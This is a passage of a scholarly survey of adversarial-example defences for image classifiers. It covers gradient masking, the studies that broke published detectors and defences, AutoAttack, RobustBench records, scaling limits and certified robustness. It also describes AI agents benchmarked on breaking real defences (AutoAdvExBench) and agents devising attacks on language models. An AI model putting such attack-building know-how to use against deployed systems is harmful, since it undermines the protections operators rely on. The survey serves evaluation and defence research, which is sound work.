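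"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three ways a defence can spoil the slope that an attacker follows. The defence can include a step that has no usable slope, such as rounding. It can use randomness, which makes the slope from a single run misleading, so the attacker averages over many runs. Or it can pass the picture through so many successive calculations that the slope shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

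A tester can often notice the problem without knowing its cause. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples where a slope-following attack finds none, yet random changes within the budget would fool the rounded toy classifier about 15% of the time. A larger budget should make attacks more successful, and an unlimited one should make them always succeed. An attack that takes many small steps should beat a single-step attack, and an attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who can't. If any of these expectations fails, the attack is probably stuck.

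### Ten detectors in 2017

The first large study of published defences found several other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. A detector only has to flag an altered picture as suspicious, not label it correctly.

All ten detectors failed. Carlini and Wagner first used an attack that was stronger than the ones the defenders had used, but was not designed to evade the detectors. Six of the ten did much worse against it than their designers had expected. One had caught 99% of simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the stronger ones and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. When they then tailored an attack to each detector, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two made a real difference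 only on simple datasets.

One detector failed because it relied on a quirk of the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Its designers had found a statistical difference between altered and ordinary pictures. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a larger square, so the pixels around the border are nearly always completely black, and the detector was picking up attacks' tendency to make them very slightly grey. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no such border. Another detector measured how typical a picture looked to the network, but on CIFAR-10 the altered picture looked more typical than the original 80% of the time.

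The study also shows how easily a tester can stop too soon. One detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged pictures on which the answers disagreed. Carlini and Wagner's first attack tailored to this detector failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. The search worked badly because the attack's objective, the quantity it tries to raise or lower, varied too much in size. A defender who stopped after this attack would have reported in good faith that the detector withstood an adaptive attack.

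### The ICLR defences of 2018

By 2018, defenders routinely tested their work against strong attacks that follow the gradient of the model's loss in many small steps. This was an improvement, but a defence could pass the test just by making the gradient useless to the attacker, whether or not its designers intended that.

According to the slides of *Advice on performing adversarial example defense evaluations* (2018), that year's ICLR conference had 13 defence papers, nine of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined all nine rather than picking weak ones. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models the defenders had set. The other two defences were adversarial training and a close relative of it.

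Four of the broken defences show how large the difference was:

| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or replacing parts of the picture at random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Using an image generator to "purify" the picture | 46% | 9% |
| Replacing each brightness value with a row of on-off switches, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

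The paper in the first row also tested rounding as a defence, much like the rounding in the toy case. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated this defence by treating the rounding step as if it changed nothing.

The paper that introduced thermometer encoding, the defence in the last row, already contained one of the warning signs, because an attacker with more information had apparently done worse. The paper reported 80% accuracy against an attacker who could see the model, but 67% against adversarial examples made on a different model. The new attack brought accuracy down to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached without the encoding. Adding the encoding had therefore made the model less robust, probably because its training used an attack that couldn't find the worst cases.

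The designers of the random-resizing defence had considered a stronger attack that would average over many more random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible", and that attack later reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

### Thirteen defences in 2020, and the honeypot

Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences differently, requiring each to have passed review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS and to illustrate a distinct idea. Where two defences seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported on every defence they selected, and all thirteen failed. Choosing this way should have made the causes of failure more varied, so it is striking how often the same causes recurred.

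The attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried on their own defences. In seven of the thirteen cases, the attack improved on the defenders' tests partly by targeting the whole defence, or something close to it, at once. In five, it did so partly by using a different search method or better settings. Three of the defences included adversarial training with an attack too weak to be useful.

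One less familiar cause was that, in five cases, the defenders' attack had an objective that didn't match its purpose. Even a search that found the objective's highest possible value might have produced a picture that didn't fool the classifier. Earlier studies had dealt with objectives that were hard to maximise. Tramèr and colleagues regarded the mismatch as a separate and deeper problem.

Tramèr and colleagues also thought that so many self-tests had failed because defenders often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. They suspected that papers like the 2018 study were partly to blame, because those papers showed the final attack but left out the failed attempts and the reasoning behind it, so readers didn't learn how to design an attack themselves. They therefore described how they developed each of their attacks, starting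 from their first reading of the defence's paper.

The honeypot defence, which lures attacks towards a planted weakness, fits this explanation well. Its designers had tested it against an attack that tried to fool the classifier and avoid detection at the same time. Against earlier attacks, they had measured an AUC of at least 0.97. The AUC is a common score for detectors. It is 1 if the detector always ranks altered pictures as more suspicious than ordinary ones, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. Carlini's first attempt, which had the same objective as the designers' attack, reduced the AUC to 0.46, and he admitted that he couldn't explain why it worked for him and not for the designers.

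He then let the attack work on only one unmet aim at a time, and the score fell to 0.02. The attack also worked without knowledge of the secret pattern the detector looked for, because an attacker can estimate it. The work took two and a half hours, and Carlini wrote that the breaks in the thirteen-defence study had taken about as long. A conference paper takes far longer than that to produce, so lack of time can't be the whole reason defenders miss these attacks.

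### Which causes were new?

Put together, the studies give a rough history of each cause:

| Cause of the false result | Early case | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| The test used a weak or badly tuned attack | Distillation, 2016 | Most of the detectors in 2017; at least one defence in 2018; five of thirteen in 2020 |
| The defence hid or spoiled the slope | Distillation, 2016 | Seven of nine in 2018; at least one of thirteen in 2020 |
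| The attack's objective was hard to search | Distillation, 2016 | At least one detector in 2017 |
| The result depended on a quirk of the dataset | A detector, 2017 | None described in 2018 or 2020 |
| The test attacked only part of the defence | Image purification, 2018 | Up to seven of thirteen in 2020 |
| Adversarial training used a weak attack | Thermometer encoding, 2018 | Three of thirteen in 2020 |
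| The objective didn't match the attacker's goal | Five of thirteen, 2020 | |

Only the last row was clearly new in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues could also build every attack from tools already in the literature, whereas Carlini and Wagner needed new objectives in 2017 and the attacks in the 2018 study required new ways to recover a slope. Up to 2020, the evidence mostly supports the pessimists' prediction that new defences fail for the same reasons as earlier ones.

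The table doesn't show how common such failures were. The first two studies covered nearly every paper of a certain kind, but the third covered thirteen hand-picked ones, so their percentages can't be compared to show a trend. The entries also differ in kind. Hiding the slope is a property of a defence, whereas most of the other rows describe testing mistakes that a researcher can make with any defence, even a good one.

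### Old mistakes after 2020

Defences continued to fail. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) described a defence that was accepted at a leading security conference even though its own figures showed that the evaluation was wrong. Its reported accuracy on MNIST was more than 60% against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). No classifier can achieve this, because every pixel lies within 0.5 of mid-grey and the attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square. The classifier has to give that square a single answer, which will be right for about one digit in ten. Carlini and his co-authors had already made this point in two earlier papers.

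The paper also reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so a competent attack can't raise the model's accuracy.

Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code and accuracy fell to 0%. The original test had used a smooth substitute for a step that didn't need one. The designers then added a component that the paper hadn't described. That version contained a rounding step that did need a smooth substitute, but the test didn't use one. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and the defence failed. A third version also failed. The designers knew of the smooth substitute, the main technique of the 2018 study, but six years after that study they twice misjudged where it was needed.

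A paper at the same conference a year earlier had claimed that attacks with a budget of 2.5, on the same scale from 0 to 1, succeeded only about 30% of the time. This is impossible, because a budget of 1 already lets an attacker replace any picture with any other. The reviewers of both papers could have caught these errors by checking a short list of impossible results, which takes no specialist knowledge. This supports the critics of what the field rewards, who expect known failures to persist wherever reviewers don't check for them.

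Other recent work is more encouraging because the researchers recognised gradient masking when they ran into it. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that read the marks on voting papers. After training, the models were often so confident that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, as had happened with distillation nine years earlier. The researchers traced the cause and got round it with a modified objective from the literature, instead of reporting that the classifiers were robust.

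*Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One compressor showed gradient masking, and its robust accuracy collapsed under adaptive attack. Another, which produced more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little robust accuracy. Attacks on it usually worked best with the true gradient, as expected when a defence doesn't mask gradients. At a larger perturbation budget of 16/255, a substitute gradient sometimes worked better, so some masking may remain. The static evaluations of 2016 couldn't have distinguished these two similar-looking defences, as adaptive testing did.

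Some defenders now run the checks on their own defences. *DRIFT* (2025) compared the calculated slope of the loss with how much the loss actually changed when the image was altered slightly, and found close agreement. That rules out the crudest kind of masking, but a slope can be accurate over tiny distances and still lead an attack to a point where it gets stuck.

Gradient masking can affect even methods that have otherwise held up. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, still treats it as a recurring pitfall. It cites work showing that some settings of TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, cause masking and make the model look more robust than it is. It also describes defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, and says that the usual tools miscalculated the gradient through that model. Other researchers have since corrected the calculation, but according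 to *Auto-ART* no single procedure covers every setting where the problem can occur.

A few researchers now mislead the attacker on purpose. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that shifts the direction an attacker infers from the model's scores. The paper claims protection only against attackers who send inputs and read scores, and the defence held up better than two rivals under two adaptive attacks. The idea is reasonable within that limited threat model, because an attacker who can't see the true gradient may not be able to replace it. However, someone who trains a substitute model and attacks that instead wouldn't need accurate scores. The defence relies on a known weakness of attacks, but unlike the 2018 defence papers, this one acknowledges that and limits its claim accordingly, so it shouldn't count as simply repeating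 their mistake.

### How broken papers get corrected

*AutoAdvExBench* notes that, by 2025, later analyses had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. These analyses appeared in separate attack papers, so a reader who finds the original defence in a conference's proceedings may see no sign that it is ineffective.

The honeypot defence shows that a better arrangement is possible. Its designers gave Carlini early access to their code and changed the design to account for the known attack before the final paper appeared, so nobody had to retract anything. The published claim still lacked an outside check.

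Carlini emailed the designers of the 2024 paper's defence six times in six weeks to ask for details of their latest repair, then asked the conference's chairs for help, but the details arrived only after he had published a complaint. Carlini says he has broken more than 30 published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones. He found it odd that so few others were doing this work, since hundreds of people had the skills, and he offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next such paper before he did. A literature that relies on one person's patience for its corrections is fragile, because defences that don't interest that person may go unchecked.

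Old code also makes defences hard to check. To build *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and their colleagues identified 211 varied papers that proposed a defence and linked to code, but they could run the defences from only 46. Most of the others still didn't run after a few hours of effort, for reasons such as outdated software libraries or missing instructions. The team stressed that this doesn't make those papers wrong. But anyone who wants to check most of these defences today must first repair or rebuild the code.

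### From guidelines to standard attacks

The field first tried to remedy these failures with advice. In a 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues advised defenders to try as hard as they can to show that their own defence fails once they have finished designing it. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because other people tuned those attacks against other defences.

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of detectors included an attacker who didn't know the defence existed, only to show that some detectors failed even then. The guide expresses regret that this wasn't made clear, and asks people to stop citing the study as a justification for testing against such an attacker.

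Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that researchers who tried to follow the guide could still evaluate their defences poorly. Croce and Hein blamed the lack of a test that worked without adjustment for each new defence, so they built AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in turn, none of which has settings for the user to choose.

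Two of the four attacks are improved versions of PGD, the standard attack that climbs the slope in steps. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size chosen by the user, and a bad choice makes the attack weak. The new versions start with large steps and halve them whenever progress stalls, each time returning to the best point found so far. The third attack looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use the slope at all, so it can expose a defence that merely hides the slope.

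One of the PGD attacks also has a new objective, designed to avoid the fault that protected distillation. Suppose a classifier gives its three highest scores as 10 for the correct category, 6 for the next and 2 for the third. The usual objective depends on the probabilities, and here the correct answer has a probability of about 98%, which leaves a usable slope. If the designers multiply every score by 100, the classifier gives the same answers as before, but the slope rounds to zero, as it did with distillation. Croce and Hein's objective uses a ratio of differences between scores:

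−(highest − second) / (highest − third)

This is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 before the multiplication and −(1000 − 600)/(1000 − 200) = −0.5 after it, so a defence can no longer gain apparent robustness by multiplying the scores.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for every new defence. AutoAttack put some of what attackers had learned since 2016 into a program that people without their experience can run, which passes on those lessons more reliably than expecting everyone to read about them.

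Researchers then looked for faults in the attacks themselves. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that the versions of PGD in the four most popular software libraries returned the last picture in the search, even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. This bug could have made a defence look stronger than it was. AutoAttack had a related flaw that mattered when people reused its pictures against other models. The paper proposed automatic warnings, each paired with a remedy.

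*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) introduced a test for the attacks used to evaluate defences. The test slightly alters the defended network so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example, then runs the defender's own attack. If the attack can't find one, its failure on the unaltered network is weak evidence that the defence works. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original evaluation failed this test, while the stronger attacks that had later broken them passed it. The test addresses the problem that the 2017 study exposed, because a tester whose first attack fails can now check whether the attack was too weak.

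These tools are the strongest evidence that the studies of broken defences produced something lasting. Researchers still make the old mistakes, mainly because nobody has to use the tools. Even AutoAttack, which takes little compute to run, can't generate a new kind of attack when a defence does something AutoAttack's designers didn't foresee.

### Can a machine find the right attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Attacks already relied heavily on automatic search, and *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that simple algorithms break image defences far more effectively than people can by hand. But a person still had to understand each defence and decide what the algorithm should search for. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022)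 automated a little more by letting a program choose and combine existing attacks, but the program did not read the paper describing each defence.

Language models can read the paper describing a defence. *AutoAdvExBench*, which Tramèr and Carlini helped create, tests whether an AI agent can do the job they had thought impossible to automate. The agent receives a description of a defence and its code, and has to produce pictures that fool it. Scoring needs no human judgement because it only checks whether the pictures fool the classifier. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 textbook versions from a Google self-study course, which are published defences rewritten to be as simple and clear as possible.

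The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, presented at ICML in 2025, has the newest scores:

| Attacker | Textbook defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The textbook versions also come from the research literature, and the agents could evidently apply the standard ideas for breaking a defence when the code was clean. The gap between the columns therefore seems to be due in large part to messy and badly documented research code, though the two sets don't contain the same defences, so other differences may matter too. The newer model was hardly better than the older one on textbook defences but broke more than twice as many real ones.

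Published attacks on some of these defences may have been in the models' training data. This probably didn't help much in the early tests, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper barely improved its results. The team also warned that a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't always refute the original defence, since some implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

Despite these reservations, the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated no longer holds. The reasoning behind it holds up better, because the agents succeed by adjusting the attack to each defence, as Tramèr and colleagues said an attacker must. The scores come from models of 2024 and 2025. AI agents have since become much better at working with unfamiliar code, so the best ones would probably score well above 37% now.

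*Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have also devised attack algorithms for language models that beat more than 30 existing methods.

For image defences, the most useful application may simply be for a conference to have an agent attack every submitted defence before the reviewers see it. The agent wouldn't need to be as good as Carlini to catch a missing smooth substitute or an impossible accuracy figure. If a defence passed this check and later failed, the cause would at least be a less basic flaw.

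## Whether image classifiers have become more robust

The best image classifiers resist attack better than they did in 2018. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a fixed test that researchers have used throughout that period, the best robust accuracy has risen from 44% to about 75%. Nearly all of the rise comes from adversarial training, the main defence that survived the attacks described so far.

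Mądry's group set out two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the attack that most raises the loss on each picture, and the outer one is to set the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) to minimize the average of these worst-case losses. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a real network, so training alternates between rough solutions to both.

### One step of adversarial training

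The recipe in Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, is typical. For each picture in a small batch, the program does the following:

1. It adds a random change within the budget, so a pixel value of 128 might start at 131.
2. It calculates how the loss would respond to each pixel value, and moves every value 2 brightness steps in the direction that raises the loss.
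3. It pulls back any value that has moved more than 8 steps from the original. The value that started at 131 might go to 133, then 135, then 136, because 137 is out of bounds.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, it adjusts the weights slightly so that the network does better on the altered pictures, which keep their original labels.

The program then throws the altered pictures away. It attacks each photograph again the next time it comes up, because the weights have changed by then. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten rounds make each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

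The four-pixel classifier from the rounding example shows what this does to the weights. It gave the cat picture a score of 8, and an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 8 steps could lower the score to −24. Suppose the picture has a fifth value, which is 30 steps above average in cats and 30 below in dogs, and the classifier adds that difference to the score. The total is now 38. An attacker who changes all five values by 8 steps lowers it by 40, to −2, and the classifier still labels the picture "dog".

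In the attacked picture, the first four pixels point towards "dog", because the attack has reversed their pattern. The fifth value still points towards "cat", because the attack could only shrink it from 30 to 22. The weight update therefore makes the classifier rely less on the four pixels and more on the fifth value. A classifier that ignored the four pixels would score 22 under the worst attack and get the answer right. But the four pixels carry some information about ordinary pictures, so ignoring them may cause a few more mistakes on those pictures.

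### Why adversarial training survived

Rounding, purification and random resizing all alter the image before it reaches the classifier, but leave the classifier itself as fragile as before. An attacker who gets past this step can exploit the same weaknesses. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, so there is no separate step to get past.

Adversarial training also needs a usable slope, because the program has to find strong attacks during training. If the network's slope were hidden, the training attack would fail too, and the network would learn little from it. Masking can still occur, as it did with thermometer encoding and some settings of TRADES, but the usual checks can reveal it.

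The network from Mądry's group has been a public target for more than eight years. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 44.04%, and as of April 2026 the leaderboard had no stronger attack on it than AutoAttack, the standard bundle of attacks. The leaderboard also includes four defences from 2019 and 2020 whose robust accuracy AutoAttack reduced to 1.35% or less.

### The record on one fixed test

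RobustBench was set up to track "the real progress in adversarial robustness", and it tests old and new models with the same attacks. Its CIFAR-10 ranking gives the following history, to which the last row adds a newer result from outside the leaderboard:

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of that model | What the model added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | Adversarial training with a strong attack |
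| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Extra photographs without human labels |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | A much larger network, with extra photographs |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Better ways of varying the training pictures |
| 2022 | No new best | | |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million generated pictures and a modified network |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million generated pictures and a better balance of size and data |
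| 2025 | 74.97% | 95.76% | A different type of network, trained for much longer |

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported the 2025 figure in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They measured it with AutoAttack, but their model was not on the leaderboard in April 2026. The top entry then was still the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

Progress has slowed a lot. The record rose by almost 22 points from 2018 to 2020 and by about 9 points in the next five years, or nearly 2 points a year. Carlini was right that the early trend broke, but the record has kept rising. Among the main entries, robust accuracy has not stayed flat and better attacks have not erased the gains, though pessimists predicted one or the other.

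Better attacks did take away some smaller gains. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds a step to a finished network that suppresses small variations in its internal values. Adding it to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that used a smooth substitute for the added step then lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. The apparent gain also disappeared when MeanSparse was added to another CIFAR-10 network, and in RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. In July 2026 *VanillaBench* still gave the uncorrected 75.28% as the robust accuracy of the best model.

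CIFAR-10 is also the easiest of the common tests. The best entry for CIFAR-100, from 2023, has a robust accuracy of 42.66%, while Wu and colleagues reported 44.07%. On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget is only 4/255, one of the strongest networks has an accuracy of 62.3% under attack and 79.7% without one.

### Ideas, data or computing power?

Many teams on the leaderboard used the same network design, so their results show roughly how much of the progress came from training methods. Among entries that used the design of Mądry's group and trained on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training pictures, the best robust accuracy rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 53.08% in 2019, 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022. This improvement of 14 points came mostly from better training methods. One of them, TRADES, scores the network separately for answering correctly on ordinary pictures and for keeping its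 answer under attack. Another disturbs the network's weights as well as the pictures during training. The 2024 entries with the same design and training data did no better than those of 2022.

The remaining gain of about 16 points, to 73.71%, came mainly from more pictures, larger networks and longer training. In 2020 one team got 65.87% from a large network trained with extra photographs and 57.14% from the same network trained without them. A theoretical result had already predicted that robustness would need more data than ordinary accuracy does.

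Extra photographs are hard to find for many tasks, so researchers began training classifiers on generated images. The quality of these images matters as well as their number. A mid-sized network trained with 100 million images from 2021 generators reached 63.38% robust accuracy. In 2023, the same design reached 67.31% with only 20 million images from a better diffusion model. That diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the gain did not depend on new photographs.

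New training methods still improve robustness, but by less when data is plentiful. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal description of each picture, as well as to withstand attacks. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% without generated pictures, but only from 67.31% to 67.86% in a similar network trained with 20 million of them. With 10,000 test pictures, each score has a sampling error of about 0.5 points, so the second gain means little on its own. However, they found small gains on all three datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

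The 2025 record shows the same pattern. Wu and colleagues replaced the usual network with a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches. This raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.31% with the same amount of generated data and number of training rounds. A larger transformer trained for five times as many rounds reached 74.97%.

Progress from new ideas can't be cleanly separated from progress due to more computing power. Someone had to think of training on generated images before computing power could be spent on it, and researchers also had to learn how to use that power well. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computing power, a network less than a third of the size did about 1 point better.

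Critics of the field's choice of problem predicted instead that robustness would rise on the standard test but hardly at all against other kinds of change. Huang and colleagues provide a limited check of this prediction. They also attacked their networks under a limit on the overall size of the change, which allows an attacker to alter a few values by far more than 8 steps. None of the networks had been trained against such attacks. The best network in their comparison had robust accuracy 17 points higher than the plainest one on the standard test and 11 points higher on this one, so most of the gain carried over to another kind of small numerical change. This is only weak evidence of how the networks would perform against an attacker who crops a logo or wears a disguise.

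### What robustness costs

Robust networks have also become better at classifying ordinary pictures. The leaderboard's best network misclassifies about 6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 13% for the network from 2018. The best undefended network misclassifies only 0.5%.

The best undefended network gets everything wrong under attack. Even so, the robust network from 2018 has higher overall accuracy only if more than 22% of inputs are attacks. For the robust network from 2024, the threshold is about 7%. More operators could therefore benefit from a robust classifier now, although 7% is still a high rate of attack for most image classifiers.

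Robust networks lose much more ordinary accuracy on harder datasets. *VanillaBench* found that the ten most robust networks on each test were less accurate than the best undefended one, by an average of about 6 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100. Part of this gap is due to older or weaker network designs. When *VanillaBench* matched the designs on ImageNet, the average gap across all 30 robust networks was 8.5 points. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* accordingly advises against using adversarial training for every model, and suggests it may suit security applications best.

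### How far can the record rise?

Bartoldson and colleagues ran the main study of the limits. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on generated datasets of up to 100 million pictures and seven levels of quality. They then fitted a formula to the losses. With perfect generated data, one version of the formula is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, so E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

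Even getting close to that level would be impractical, because it would take an estimated 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) had also found that larger networks did not become proportionately more robust.

The plateau is extrapolated from networks whose robustness is far below it. These networks all used one family of designs and much the same training method, so the estimate describes the limits of that approach. A better method might plateau at a different level, or reach the same level with much less compute. The formula did make one successful prediction, when Bartoldson and colleagues used it to choose the size and training data of new networks that beat the existing record.

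### Do people do any better?

A limit below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some attacked pictures no longer have a right answer. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, tried to classify the attacked versions and rated their confidence.

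The three people were right about 64% of the time. Assuming they would also have recognised the 7,371 pictures the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

Some of the pictures no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice. In one case, the attack had altered a picture of a horse so much that people disagreed with the label. Most of the other invalid pictures showed nothing clear.

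A network that classified pictures exactly as people do would therefore still get about one in ten wrong on this test, and each error would count as a successful attack on the leaderboard. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the tested network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

This refines the claim that the problem is unsolved but doesn't overturn it, because people could still recognise 1,902 of the pictures that fooled the network, or 72% of its failures. The gap between the best networks and a human score of 90% has narrowed from 46 points in 2018 to about 16. Closing the rest with current methods seems to require a very large amount of computation.

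The 90% figure is less certain than its later use suggests. All three judges worked on the study, and with more judges, more pictures would probably have passed as valid. AutoAttack also generated the pictures to fool the network, so an attack aimed at people might fool them more often. Bartoldson and colleagues say their figures don't measure this.

The human ceiling probably depends on the network under attack, too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work finding that pictures made to fool robust networks fool people more easily. A small change that fools an undefended network usually looks like faint noise, but one that fools a robust network often looks like part of another animal. If the ceiling does depend on the network, more attacked pictures will become invalid as networks improve, and the highest meaningful score on the test will fall.

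### What has followed the human test

Two works from January 2025 also questioned the budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an informal demonstration in which a lecture audience classified attacked pictures from a limited set of categories. The audience chose the wrong category that the attacker had targeted, although no pixel value had changed by more than 8/255. The paper reports no score for the demonstration.

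The other work, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), tested whether people could spot altered pictures. They succeeded more than 80% of the time at a budget of 8/255, and more than half the time at 4/255. This makes it harder to call the standard budget imperceptible, though it doesn't show that people misread the altered pictures.

Even the best robust networks don't classify pictures in roughly the way people do, which suggests that invalid pictures don't explain most of the remaining gap. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the full range of images that a network confidently puts in one category. For an undefended network, this includes images that look like random noise to a person. The range was narrower in more robust networks, but even in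 the most robust of the 18 they tested, it was vastly wider than the range of natural pictures.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared robust ImageNet classifiers directly with people. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, such as a picture that one labelled "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

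The four classifiers behind the pictures matched a person's choice 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority view of the other people matched it 85% to 87% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers used for each picture gave opposite answers and each person could agree with only one. None of the four did noticeably better than the rest, which is more informative than the average.

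A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers, which had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were unusual by design. But people usually agreed on the pictures, so the classifiers' mistakes can't all be due to ambiguous images.

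### Proving robustness instead of measuring it

A better attack could lower any of these robust accuracies, which is why some researchers work on certified defences instead.

One method tracks ranges of values through the network. In the four-pixel example, a budget of 1 lets the first two values vary from 137 to 139 and the other two from 133 to 135. The score must then lie between 4 and 12, so no attack within that budget can change the label from cat to dog. With a budget of 8, the score can range from −24 to 40, and the proof fails. In a deep network, each layer passes its ranges to the next. The calculation uses the worst case for each number separately, even when those cases can't occur together, so the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything.

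Designers can train a network to keep the ranges narrow, but the network then loses a lot of accuracy. One such network from 2020, listed on RobustBench, classifies only 44.73% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and AutoAttack measures 32.64%, so the true figure lies within that 0.4-point range. The true figure for the network with 73.71% could be lower, and nobody knows by how much.

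### How randomised smoothing works

Randomised smoothing, which works with almost any classifier, runs the classifier on many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the next most common one. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than

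R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The formula works because altering the picture by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much. The winner's share can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). In the example, this lower bound is about 74% when r is 0.32 and 50% when r is 0.64, at which point the runner-up could tie. The argument holds regardless of how the classifier works or how the attacker chooses the alteration.

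Nobody knows pA exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and the user can choose how small. If that chance is 0.1% and all 1,000 noisy copies of a picture get the same answer, the lower bound on pA is only about 0.993, and the radius for σ = 0.5 can't exceed about 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to about 1.9. Certifying a large radius therefore takes a lot of computation for every picture.

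More noise would also enlarge the radius if the votes stayed the same, but noisier pictures are harder to classify.
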